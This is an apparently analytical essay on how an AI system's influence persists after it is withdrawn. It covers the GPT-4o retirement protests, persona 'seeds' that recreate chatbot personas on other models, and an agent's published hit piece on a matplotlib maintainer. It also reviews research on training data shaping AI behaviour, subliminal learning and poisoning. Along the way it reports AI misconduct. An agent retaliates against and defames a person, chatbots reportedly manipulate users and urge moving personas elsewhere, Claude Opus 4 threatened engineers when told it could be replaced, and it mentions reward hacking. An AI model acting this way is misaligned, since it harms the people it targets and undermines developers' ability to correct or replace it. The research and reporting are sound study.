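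The reaction to a later retirement also supports the customer explanation. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December, and users again threatened to cancel. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quoted one user who said no other model was usable for cybersecurity research and another who praised its writing. But ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発 「GPT-4o」に続き、旧モデルの存続求める声* also quoted a user who said it felt like losing a friend. Either people grow attached to models other than GPT-4o, or they now describe any tool that suits them as a friend.

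The argument that GPT-4o influenced people rests on how they became attached to it. They talked with it, often for months, and OpenAI had trained it in ways that made those conversations pleasant. In April 2025, the company released an update that made the model praise almost anything a user said, then withdrew the update within days. Seven lawsuits filed that November alleged that GPT-4o had emotionally manipulated users in long conversations, according to IT之家.

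Neither Lai's study nor the news reports describe GPT-4o asking users to campaign for it. In a press release, the #keep4o movement alleges that after the January announcement, OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as positive and safe. The protest continued, and the campaigners added the alleged instruction to their grievances.

An AI system can leave followers behind without intending to. What they do later is part of its legacy only if their earlier conversations with it caused them to do it. A user who would have protested just as hard over losing any other useful software is defending a practical interest, and will probably stop once a good substitute appears. Someone who mourns Rui became attached through the conversations, and may not accept even a better model as a substitute. Lai's figures suggest that both kinds of people took part, but don't show how many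 of the attached users were still campaigning a year later.

### Spiral personas

In the GPT-4o campaign, people asked a company to restore a particular model. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described a different kind of following, in which users tried to keep a character, or persona, going on whatever model would produce it. A persona is the personality that a chatbot keeps up in conversation, with a name, a manner and apparent wishes. Lopez read through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and found the same story many times. She calls the characters "spiral personas" because spirals are a constant theme in their texts.

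Her account runs roughly as follows, although she notes that the timing varies and that she arranged some of it for the sake of the story:

1. In April 2025, a user of GPT-4o reports that the chatbot has "awakened" or that someone has emerged in it. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun by pasting in a prompt written to bring this about.
2. In May, the user introduces the persona on Reddit, usually with a short preface followed by a long text that the chatbot wrote about its own consciousness. The account's earlier interests fade, and the chatbot writes most of its comments. Users call the pair a "dyad".
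3. From about June, the pair takes up a project. Many write and test "seeds", short prompts meant to evoke similar personas in other people's chatbots, and post them online. Others save a "spore", a file describing one persona in enough detail to recreate it later. Some start forums or websites, campaign for AI rights, or write manifestos that they hope will enter the training data of later models.
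4. By July, some users only copy messages back and forth while two chatbots talk to each other. The topics are mostly self-awareness and the Spiral, a half-religious symbol of unity and growth.
5. In August, activity drops. Lopez thinks that the removal of GPT-4o on 7 August was the likely cause. Users mourned it, and some of their accounts went back to earlier interests.

Seeds and spores matter most for what remains after a cut-off, because they work on other companies' models. Lopez reports that users often moved a persona to another model, in many cases apparently at the chatbot's suggestion. She tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right kind. Even if OpenAI had deleted every copy of GPT-4o that summer, someone with a saved file could still have produced something similar on another model. Lopez expects these personas to survive on open models, which anyone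 can download and run, even if every large company suppresses them.

The protesters whom Lai studied hardly ever talked about moving their companion elsewhere. Many thought it existed only in GPT-4o, so their only option was to press OpenAI to restore the model. An operator can settle with these users by doing so. Other users, some of whom may also have protested, regard a persona as a pattern that can survive a change of model, and they can move it to another model without the operator's consent.

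Lopez looked for accounts that fitted a pattern and found many, which shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. By her figures, ChatGPT had about 190 million daily users, so 1,000 such accounts would be one user in 190,000. She lists heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group of similar Reddit users without a spiral persona. She also saw mostly what people chose to post. When a user writes that the chatbot suggested moving to another model, a reader usually cannot check who raised the idea first.

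Her explanation is as uncertain as her numbers. Lopez treats the persona as the one that acts, and the underlying language model as the material it lives in. She calls most of these relationships parasitic because the persona feeds the user's false beliefs and the user then spreads the persona. A parasite in this sense doesn't need a plan. She takes seriously the possibility that the AI acts deliberately, but thinks it most likely that the chatbots arrived by accident at a pattern that spreads.

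One of the first commenters on the post objected that this leaves out users' reasons for acting. If users believe they have found a conscious being in distress, the commenter argued, they would post strange texts on Reddit for the same reason that anyone helps a stranger, and their behaviour would be misguided altruism. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christians as hosts of an infectious text without mentioning that they believe it. A second commenter preferred her approach, arguing that texts that claim sentience and demand rights will spread better whether or not the claims are true. The first replied that texts spread only through people's choices, so predicting how far they will spread requires explaining those choices.

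Lopez answered that good motives don't settle the matter, because an ant infected with a fungus might also feel happy to spread it. She also said that many users act partly from an inflated sense of importance that the chatbot encouraged. The disagreement matters after a cut-off because, if beliefs drive the behaviour, people can continue without any chatbot, and might stop if they came to doubt that it had a mind. If the behaviour depends on a steady flow of generated text, it needs a running model, though any suitable model will do. The drop in August 2025 fits the second explanation somewhat better, but it is weak evidence for either because GPT-4o came back within days and Lopez had no count of accounts before and after.

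### Movements that lost their leaders

Some human movements have done well after losing their leader. When a mob killed Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, in 1844, several men claimed to be his successor. Most members followed Brigham Young, who headed a standing council of twelve, and the church now reports more than 17 million members. The Hasidic movement Chabad has grown since its leader, Menachem Mendel Schneerson, died in 1994 without a successor. He had sent emissaries all over the world to run local centres, and they had his talks in print and on tape.

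Peru's Shining Path had depended much more on one man. Police captured its founder, Abimael Guzmán, in September 1992. The next year he called from prison for peace talks, his followers split over whether to obey, and the group's violence fell sharply.

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often movements outlast their leaders, because people remember the ones that survived. Political scientists have compiled larger samples, mostly of armed groups. Jordan (2009), in *When Heads Roll*, examined 298 incidents between 1945 and 2004 in which a terrorist organisation lost a leader to death or arrest. Groups that had lost leaders were no more likely to collapse than groups in general. Older, larger and religious groups were particularly resistant, and for many of them losing a leader was associated with a lower rate of collapse.

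Price (2012), in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, found nearly the opposite in 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008. A group whose leader was killed or captured in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as a group that kept its leader. The effect fell by about half over the first ten years and disappeared after roughly twenty. Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, studied 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders in 90 campaigns between 1975 and 2003. Campaigns were more likely to end, and governments more likely to win, when an attempt succeeded than when it failed.

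Part of the disagreement comes from what each author counted. Jordan included senior figures below the top, whose loss should matter less, while Price looked only at the top leader. They also measured different outcomes: Jordan asked whether a group collapsed soon after the loss, and Price asked whether it ended earlier than it otherwise would have. If a group lost its leader in its third year and dissolved in its eighth, Jordan could count that as a failure of the policy, while Price could count the group as having ended early. Johnston measured who won a war, and a government can win while remnants of the group survive.

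The choice of comparison group matters at least as much. Governments put the most effort into finding the leaders of strong groups, and a group that lasts thirty years has far more time to lose a leader than one that lasts three. Both facts make groups that lose leaders look tougher than average for reasons unrelated to the loss. Johnston's comparison of successful and failed attempts handles this better than a comparison with groups that nobody targeted. Whether a raid or an air strike succeeds depends partly on luck, so the failed attempts show what might have happened to similar groups that kept their leaders. His result deserves the most weight on whether removal has any effect. Jordan and Price disagree about religious groups, which Price found easier to end than nationalist ones, but both found that long-established groups withstand the loss of a leader better than young ones.

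A group's age is probably a proxy for three things it acquires over time. The first is an organisation in which people have jobs that don't depend on the leader's daily instructions. The second is a recognised successor, or a rule for choosing one, which helps to prevent the kind of split that followed Guzmán's arrest. The third is a doctrine that members can copy and teach, which lets newcomers join without meeting the founder. Chabad managed without a successor because its organisation and doctrine were so strong.

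None of these studies covers people who miss a chatbot. Insurgents risk prison and death, and their leaders plan attacks and control money, whereas GPT-4o gave its users no orders. The three supports are still easy to look for in the GPT-4o campaign. It has some organisation, including an archive of testimonies and the July coalition. It lacks a successor, since its members reject the newer models that OpenAI offers them. They can copy the testimonies but not the model. If the weights were published, anyone could run GPT-4o, and OpenAI could not withdraw it again.

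Spiral personas have weaker organisations, mostly forums and chat groups. But a saved prompt is easy to copy, and any model that responds to it can serve as a successor. If Lopez is right about how well the prompts work, the personas' followers depend less on GPT-4o than the much more visible campaign does.

### Recruits per follower

All three supports help a movement to survive by keeping people in it longer or by making it easier to bring in others. The transmission rate, R, combines the two. For followers, it is the average number of new followers whom each one recruits before giving up:

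R = recruits per month × months active

Suppose a fifth of followers give up each month, so the average follower stays for five months. If each recruits 0.1 people a month, R is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A group of 1,000 then loses 200 people in the first month and gains 100, which leaves 900. It shrinks by another 10% every month after that. The table shows what happens to 1,000 followers if the agent stops and nothing else changes.

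| Recruits per follower each month | R | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 282 | 23 | 2 |
| 0.18 | 0.9 | 785 | 483 | 298 |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.22 | 1.1 | 1,268 | 2,040 | 3,281 |

In the last three rows, recruitment per follower differs between successive rows by only one person every fifty months, yet after five years one group has shrunk by 70%, another is unchanged and the third has more than tripled. A group with R at 0.9 is dying out, but slowly enough that most of it would remain after a year. This is one reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from the persistence of the GPT-4o campaign, since eight months of activity is compatible with R above or below 1.

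A running agent can hide a low R by recruiting people itself. If R is 0.5 and the agent brings in 100 newcomers a month, a following of 1,000 stays at 1,000, because each month 200 people leave, members recruit 100 and the agent recruits the other 100. From outside, this following looks the same as one that sustains itself without an agent. The difference becomes visible only after the cut-off, when the following that relied on the agent starts to lose a tenth of its members every month.

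An operator could estimate R before withdrawing the system by asking newcomers who recruited them. When the size of a following is steady, R equals the share of newcomers recruited by other followers. In the example, followers recruited 100 of the 200 newcomers, so R is 0.5.

The average can also depend on very few people. If 95 out of 100 followers recruit nobody and the other five recruit twelve each, R is 0.6. If two of those five lose interest, R falls to 0.36.

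A cut-off can also raise or lower R. It may anger followers into recruiting harder, as Lai's interpretation of the first protest suggests, but it also leaves them with less to offer recruits. Nobody who joins the GPT-4o campaign in 2027 will be able to form the attachment its founders had, because they formed it by talking with the model. A newcomer to a spiral persona, however, can paste in a seed and have much the same experience as the person who posted it.

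Nobody has measured R for the followers of any AI system, but the main GPT-4o petition gives a rough ceiling for one kind of act. It had more than 20,000 signatures around the time of the retirement and 23,930 in October. Even if earlier signatories recruited all the new ones, each brought in fewer than 0.2 people on average over eight months. Signing is a weak sign of commitment, and signatures remain after people lose interest, so the total doesn't measure how many supporters are still active. It does suggest that the campaign has kept existing supporters far better than it has found new ones.

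## Published content after its author is gone

A published text can outlast both its author and its author's followers, because a web server keeps sending it to anyone who requests it. Other people may also have saved, archived or quoted it before an operator cuts off the agent that wrote it. Its later influence depends on how long those copies last, who reads them and whether the same readers see a correction.

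In the best-documented case so far, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh in February 2026. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is Shambaugh's own account and the first of four posts about the case. Matplotlib's maintainers were receiving so many poor contributions written with AI that they had begun to require that a human understand any new code. The agent, MJ Rathbun, submitted a change that it measured as making one operation 36% faster. Shambaugh, who had written up the task himself so that a beginner could learn from it, closed the submission under the new rule.

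On 11 February, the agent published about 1,100 words on its blog, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice and insecurity. It had gone through his earlier contributions and searched the web for personal information, and he says it presented invented details as fact. It then linked to the attack in a comment on the closed request. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted the comment the next day. In *Two Hours of War*, the agent (Rathbun, 2026) listed the steps of its "counterattack", the last of which was making the attack "a permanent public record". The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed up.

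Six days after the attack, an anonymous person came forward as the operator. Their statement, which The Shamblog reproduces, described a social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator claimed to have sent it mostly messages of five to ten words, and said they had not ordered the attack or read it before publication. After hearing about the angry reactions, the operator told the agent to "act more professional".

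The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator never explained why the agent kept running for those six days, submitting code and writing blog posts. Stopping it on the first day would have prevented the later posts, but the attack was already public.

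Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without instructions, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. His best evidence for the first possibility is the agent's GitHub activity, which ran for 59 hours without a long break, with the attack appearing eight hours in. The research and long posts came faster than a person could have produced them by hand. The operator's own statement had spelling mistakes and read quite differently from the posts.

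For the second possibility, he noted that the operator is anonymous, that nobody has activity logs from outside GitHub, and that the operator could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours. For the third, he cited a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

These odds are one person's estimate, and he was the target. The activity record is good evidence that a program was running, but it doesn't rule out that someone gave the program a one-line instruction. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* also warned against reading a wish to hurt people into the agent's posts. Some of the agent's writing consisted of fill-in-the-blank sentences about what it had learned that day, as if someone had told it to write up every bug fix as a personal discovery.

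In all three scenarios, a human could have taken the attack down. The operator published the statement on the agent's blog, so they evidently had enough access to delete the other posts.

### Where the copies went

The original page was on GitHub Pages, which turns files in a GitHub account into a website. The agent had saved the post in two folders. GitHub keeps earlier versions of each file, so a post deleted from the website stays in the file history until someone rewrites that history. Any other user could also copy all the files to their own account, and that copy would remain even if the agent's account were deleted.

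Until the cut-off, the agent could have withdrawn its own page and its own comment. It did delete one comment, because the link in it was wrong. Afterwards, someone else has to act, and who that is depends on the copy:

| Copy | Who can remove it | What the removal leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| The page on the agent's blog | The operator or GitHub | Every other copy |
| Copies of the files in other accounts | Each account holder or GitHub | Downloads on people's own computers |
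| The comment on matplotlib's page | The operator, matplotlib's maintainers or GitHub | Notification emails that GitHub has already sent |
| A copy in a web archive | The archive | The page on the blog, if it is still up |
| Quotations in articles and blogs | Each publisher | Quotations by all the others |
| A search result | The search engine | The page itself |
| Private downloads and readers' memories | Nobody with power over the others | |

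Someone who wants the whole text gone has to persuade each of these people separately, and many of them have no duty to agree. American law generally doesn't hold a host liable for what its users post. In the European Union, people can ask a search engine to stop showing a page in searches for their name, but the page stays up and other searches can still find it.

Shambaugh quoted long passages of the attack to answer them, so many people will have read it first in his reply. *Incident 1373*, the AI Incident Database's public record of the case, lists six reports, four of which are his own posts. A reader who starts there sees the accusation together with his explanation. Deleting the agent's blog would leave these quotations in place but stop readers from checking them against the original.

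This may be why Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record instead of deleting it. He also asked the operator to shut the agent down. By the time he wrote about these requests, the account had become inactive.

Quoting can also introduce new errors. Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article on the case with quotations that Shambaugh had never written, including a warning that inaccurate content can become part of a lasting public record. His blog blocks AI tools from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica admitted that an AI tool had produced them and retracted the article. Shambaugh's blog still links to an archived copy as evidence.

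Smaller changes of meaning are harder to notice. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog instead of to his account or the full discussion. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* summarised this as a quarter of commenters believing the agent. But one person can write many comments, and someone can agree that good code deserves a fair review without believing the claims about Shambaugh's character. Shambaugh didn't describe a systematic count, and without a control group nobody can tell how many of these commenters already shared the agent's view of AI contributions.

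The agent's posts stayed online for at least two months after it became inactive. Financial Express's *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* reported that the attack was still online and open to search engines. *Two Hours of War* was still up on 29 March. *About MJ Rathbun*, the agent's profile page, was up on 16 April and still described it as "actively contributing" to software projects. The site's status since then is unconfirmed.

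Shambaugh's account of the attack seems to have spread further than the attack itself. In November 2026, Matias (2026), who researches online communities, asked on social media for examples of AI agents used for harassment and linked to Shambaugh's account rather than to the attack.

### Most pages disappear, and readers leave sooner

Many web pages don't last a decade, although Rathbun called its record permanent. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), the Pew Research Center sampled almost a million pages that a web archive had saved between 2013 and 2023, and tested in October 2023 whether they still worked. By then, 38% of the pages from 2013 were gone, compared with about a quarter of the whole sample and 8% of the pages from 2023. Usually the website still existed and only the page was missing.

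If the invented agent's 200 articles disappeared at the same rate as the 2013 pages, about 76 would be gone after ten years. At a constant rate, roughly 4.7% of the remaining articles would disappear each year, and half of the 200 would be gone after 14 or 15 years. They might disappear sooner, because somebody has to keep paying for the website, and an operator who has shut down the agent has little reason to.

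Posts on social media disappear faster. Pew also followed a sample of posts on Twitter, now X, from the spring of 2023 and found that nearly one in five were no longer publicly visible within a few months. In 60% of those cases, the whole account had gone private or disappeared. An operator who deletes an agent's account usually removes its posts too, but changing only the password leaves them up.

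Published content usually stays online long after most of its readers have stopped visiting. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) repeatedly checked how many times Twitter had shown individual posts to its users. The typical post received half its views within about 80 minutes, and after a day about 95% of posts were gaining almost no more views. People keep reading news articles for somewhat longer. On a news site that Dezső and colleagues (2006) studied in *Dynamics of Information Access on the Web*, the typical article received half its visits within about 36 hours.

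Later visits to those articles followed a power law, a curve that drops quickly at first and then flattens out, so a small number of readers kept arriving. If visits had fallen at a constant rate, only about a millionth of an article's readers would have arrived after the first 30 days, which is 20 halvings. Political persuasion by AI also seems to fade quickly and then slowly, though probably for different reasons.

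The few people who read a text about a named person years later may matter more than the many who read it when it first appears. Thousands of people read about Shambaugh in February 2026, but his reply was easy to find then and most of them had no decision to make about him. Someone who searches for his name in 2029 may be considering him for a job. Shambaugh was especially worried about employers who have a chatbot do that search. Page views don't distinguish a prospective employer from someone who read the attack out of curiosity.

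### Retracted papers

Scientific papers stay in use much longer than blog posts, and journals can formally retract them. When a journal retracts a paper, it tells readers not to rely on the findings but normally leaves the text available with a notice attached. Papers list the works they cite, so researchers can count how often later papers still cite a retracted one.

*Governing Knowledge in the Scientific Community* (Furman, Jensen and Murray, 2012) compared retracted biomedical papers with similar unretracted ones and found that retraction cut a paper's yearly citations by about 65%. A paper that would have received 20 citations a year would still receive about seven.

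Most of the remaining citations don't mention the retraction. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages that cited retracted biomedical papers after the retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged it, and the others discussed the papers in much the same way as authors had before. Some of the citing authors had probably finished writing before the notice appeared. The study also found that citations of old retracted papers eventually stopped, so even this kind of text fades, but far more slowly than a social media post.

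Late publication can't explain every case. *Continued post-retraction citation of a fraudulent clinical trial report* (Schneider, Ye and colleagues, 2020) tracks citations of a 2005 trial of a dietary supplement for lung disease. The journal retracted the trial report in 2008 because the data were false, but other authors were still citing it 11 years later. Of the 112 later citations whose wording the researchers could check, 107 did not mention the retraction, and 44 of those described the trial in some detail.

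Withdrawn papers continue to be cited partly because the retraction notice is separate from the text. Someone citing the paper may have saved the file before the retraction, or copied the reference from another paper without opening the original, and so never see the notice. Likewise, people who read a quotation from Rathbun's attack won't see the reply unless they look it up.

Few blogs or agents have anything like a retraction procedure. A journal has an editor who can attach a retraction notice to a paper years after its author has died or left the field. If an agent's operator is anonymous and has lost interest, nobody is responsible for adding a notice to what the agent published.

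### Why corrections only partly work

Readers who see, understand and remember a correction often still rely on the original claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

In the classic experiment in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), people read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet. Some participants later read a correction that the closet had been empty. Everyone then answered questions about the fire, such as what might have caused the explosions. Many who had read the correction still blamed the paint and gas, although they could recall the correction when asked directly.

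One explanation is that people build a story of what happened, and the correction removes a piece without replacing it. Once they learn the closet was empty, they have no cause for the explosions, so they fall back on the only one they have heard of. Johnson and Seifert tested this by giving some participants evidence of arson as another cause, and those participants mentioned the paint and gas much less often. Another explanation is that people store the claim and the correction as separate memories, and a question about the explosions brings back the claim more readily than the correction. Both explanations may be right.

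Estimates of how much misinformation still influences people after it is corrected vary widely. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a small remaining effect on average, a correlation of about 0.05, where 0 would mean that the correction had removed the influence completely. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants and found a much larger remaining effect, between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. Psychologists usually consider an effect above 0.8 large.

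The two teams selected different experiments, and results from invented stories about fires may not carry over to claims about real people. Their figures differ too much to use either as a forecast for an agent's articles. Both support the narrower conclusion that a correction usually leaves some of the influence in place.

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they formed a coherent story, fitted the audience's view of the world or came from the source of the original claim. Corrections worked less well after a delay, after people had heard the claim several times, or when people trusted the claim's source.

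Warning people also helps. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation in memory*, told some participants in detail about the effect before they read the story. The warning reduced their reliance on the withdrawn claim about as much as giving them an alternative explanation did. Combining the two reduced it further but did not eliminate it.

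Cutting off an agent makes two of these conditions harder to meet. The original source can no longer publish a correction, unless the operator does so on the same blog under the same name. If nobody starts checking the agent's work until it has stopped, the corrections will come late. An operator who finds serious errors could have the agent correct them before shutting it down, or keep control of its accounts and post the corrections there.

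Shambaugh met several of the conditions without the operator's help. He published his account the day after the attack, before most people had heard the story. It also gave readers another explanation for the closed request: the project required a human contributor and had reserved the task for beginners. In the third post on The Shamblog, he judged that the reply had worked, at least for now. He credited his preparation, since he already knew how such agents behaved, had removed much of his personal information from the web, and had hours to spend on an answer. He doubted that the next thousand targets would be as prepared.

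A vague retraction can create a new error. When Ars Technica retracted the article, it said the article had not met its standards but did not mention the invented quotations. According to Shambaugh, some readers concluded that the story of the attack was itself false. He asked the site to restore the full text and give the specific reason for the retraction.

A correction can't help people who never see it, however well it is worded. Suppose a correction removes 80% of a claim's influence on those who read it but reaches only 30% of the original audience. It then removes 24% of the total influence (0.8 × 0.3). Perfecting the wording would raise this to 30%, while reaching twice as many people with the same wording would raise it to 48%.

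### A film, a radio priest and the groups that followed

Two economists have measured effects of published material that lasted for years or decades after people saw or heard it. In both cases, organisations did much to sustain the effect.

*The Birth of a Nation* (Ang, 2023) studies the 1915 film of the same name, which portrayed the founders of the Ku Klux Klan as heroes and Black Americans as a threat. Touring companies took the film from town to town for about five years, so it reached counties at different times. This let Ang compare violence in each county just before and after the film arrived. Lynchings and race riots rose about fivefold in the month after a first screening.

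To measure the longer effects, Ang had to account for the possibility that the companies chose towns where people already sympathised with the Klan. The film needed a suitable theatre, so he used the locations of theatres built before its release to predict where it would be shown. The film increased support for the Klan in the 1920s, and counties where it had been shown were about three times as likely as others to have a local chapter by 1930. A century later, they still had more hate groups and hate crimes. The method assumes that having a theatre did not itself make a county more open to the Klan. Ang checked for other differences between the counties, but such checks cannot rule out all of them.

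The first Klan had died out in the 1870s. William Simmons founded a second one in Georgia in late 1915, shortly before the film opened in Atlanta, and advertised it alongside the film. Five years later, when most of the tour was over, the new Klan still had only a few thousand members. In 1920, Simmons hired two publicists, who built a national sales force. According to *Hatred and Profits* (Fryer and Levitt, 2012), each new member paid $10 to join, the local recruiter kept $4, and managers further up took shares of the rest. Millions of people joined over the next few years.

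The order of events helps to separate the film's effect from the Klan's. Violence rose within weeks, before most counties had a chapter, so the film could have that effect without the Klan. Mass membership came only when paid recruiters went looking for members, and they found more where the film had been shown. Members then met every week, held marches and ran candidates for office, whereas most people had seen the film once. Ang's comparison includes everything that followed from the film's arrival, so it can't show how much of the later effect depended on the Klan. But a screening in 1916 could lead people born in the 1980s to commit hate crimes only if families, neighbours or organisations passed something on.

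Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, studied Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest whose radio programme had tens of millions of American listeners in the 1930s. Coughlin first supported President Franklin Roosevelt, then turned against him, and by the end of the decade was broadcasting antisemitic and pro-fascist talks. Hills block radio signals, so some places received him clearly and others nearby did not, for reasons unrelated to politics. Wang used these differences to estimate the effect of exposure. One standard deviation more exposure, roughly the difference between average and good reception, lowered Roosevelt's 1936 vote share by about 2 percentage points. Part of the effect persisted after Coughlin left the air in 1940.

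Places with better reception in the late 1930s were also more likely to have a branch of the German American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, and bought fewer war bonds. Coughlin's broadcasts seem to have made it easier for the Bund to establish itself, though he did not found it. He was more directly involved in the Christian Front, which his listeners set up in 1938 after he called for such a movement. Its members held rallies and organised boycotts of Jewish shops, and the Boston branch was still holding meetings after his last broadcast.

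The votes are harder to attribute to an organisation. Neither the Bund nor the Christian Front was large enough to sway national elections, so many listeners probably kept the low opinion of Roosevelt they had formed while Coughlin was on the air. These listeners had heard him every week for years, so they are a poor comparison for someone who reads one article by an agent.

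## Text that later AI systems learn from

Text written by an agent that has since been cut off can influence other AI systems as well as people. A developer may include it in the training data for a new model, or a chatbot with live search may find it while answering a question. Another agent may also read it in a shared file, a message or saved notes while doing a job.

Training has the most lasting effect because it changes the model's weights. Once a developer has copied a page and trained a model on it, deleting the page changes neither the copy nor the weights. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and plans to retire the last versions in January 2027, so anything the model learned from a web page could shape its answers for more than two and a half years. Live search and stored notes don't change the weights, so text that reaches a system through them stops influencing it when the system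 can no longer find the text.

| Route | How long the influence lasts | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Until the developer retires the model, or longer if later models learn from the same data | The developer, but nobody once other people have downloaded the weights |
| Live search | As long as a copy is online and a search engine lists it | Whoever hosts the copy, or the search engine |
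| Notes and messages | Until someone deletes them or agents stop reading them | Whoever runs the system that stores them |

### Does writing about AI change how AI behaves?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, mostly web pages. Developers then teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which is called post-training. If the web mostly portrays AI systems as deceitful, a model might learn to predict that an AI assistant will deceive people, and then deceive them when it acts as one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended.

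Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four versions of a fairly small model on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. The first version learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed other non-human minds as villains, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents (about 1% of the total) that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

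The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model had to choose whether to design a successor that served its developers' goals or the model's own. The synthetic documents covered only some of these scenarios, with about 2,800 documents for each.

| Training text | Misaligned choices in covered scenarios | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
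|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI therefore led the models to make worse choices. Adding several billion tokens of examples of AI behaving badly made little further difference, and none in scenarios that the new documents didn't cover. Examples of good behavior had a much larger effect. They often showed an AI considering the harmful option and explaining why it chose the other one. A model trained without writing about AI would rarely have seen such explanations.

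Much of the difference remained after identical post-training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The version trained on extra bad examples had behaved worse than the ordinary one before post-training, but behaved better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after post-training.

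These were small models choosing between two written answers, and the researchers had the budget for only one training run per version. They left out reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results and which companies now use heavily. The evidence on heavier post-training is mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites one study in which the effects of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, and another in which they tended to disappear after a model was trained to reason.

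Training a model on a large set of documents written to shape its behaviour can fail. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a test to score well without doing the task, as compatible with good behaviour. Models that learn reward hacking sometimes begin to misbehave in other ways too, and the documents did not prevent this. Earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues had succeeded with a similar approach, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026).

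Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, believes that writing about AI has affected its models. In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told that it could be replaced. Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic now attributes the origin of this behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil. *Teaching Claude why*, published by Anthropic, reports that training on documents about Claude's written principles, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved behaviour in tests that did not resemble the training text. This is a company's account of its own models, but those models are far more capable than the ones Tice and colleagues trained.

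### One author's share

All these experiments changed far more text than one agent could publish. If the invented agent's 200 articles average 1,300 tokens, they total 260,000 tokens, or about one in two million of the tokens Tice and colleagues used. Their synthetic documents contained about 21,000 times as many tokens as the articles and lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 36 percentage points. If influence were proportional to length, the agent's articles would change that rate by less than 0.002 percentage points.

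That figure could be higher if the articles were used late in pretraining. Tice and colleagues got nearly as much lasting improvement from a tenth as much text added in the last 1% of pretraining, which would bring the estimate to about 0.02 points. But the agent can't choose when a developer uses its articles, and filters for quality and duplicates may remove many of them first. The same arithmetic applies to manifestos that users of spiral personas write in the hope of influencing later models. It offers less reassurance about deliberate poisoning, because someone who designs text to change a model's behaviour may need only a small number of documents, however large the training set.

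An author's small share of all the training text can still be a large share of the text on a subject few people have written about. A model can learn about Scott Shambaugh only from pages that mention him, and MJ Rathbun's attack is one of those. But models often fail to learn facts that appear in only a few documents, so a model may learn nothing from a single article about an obscure person.

Live search is probably the more important route for rare subjects. An agent that wrote a negligible share of the web could still have written three of the ten pages that a chatbot opens about an obscure software bug. A person reading those pages might notice that all three came from the same blog, but the chatbot's summary may not mention it.

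### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on a trait through text that doesn't mention the trait, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student" copy of the same original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls far more often than it had before this training.

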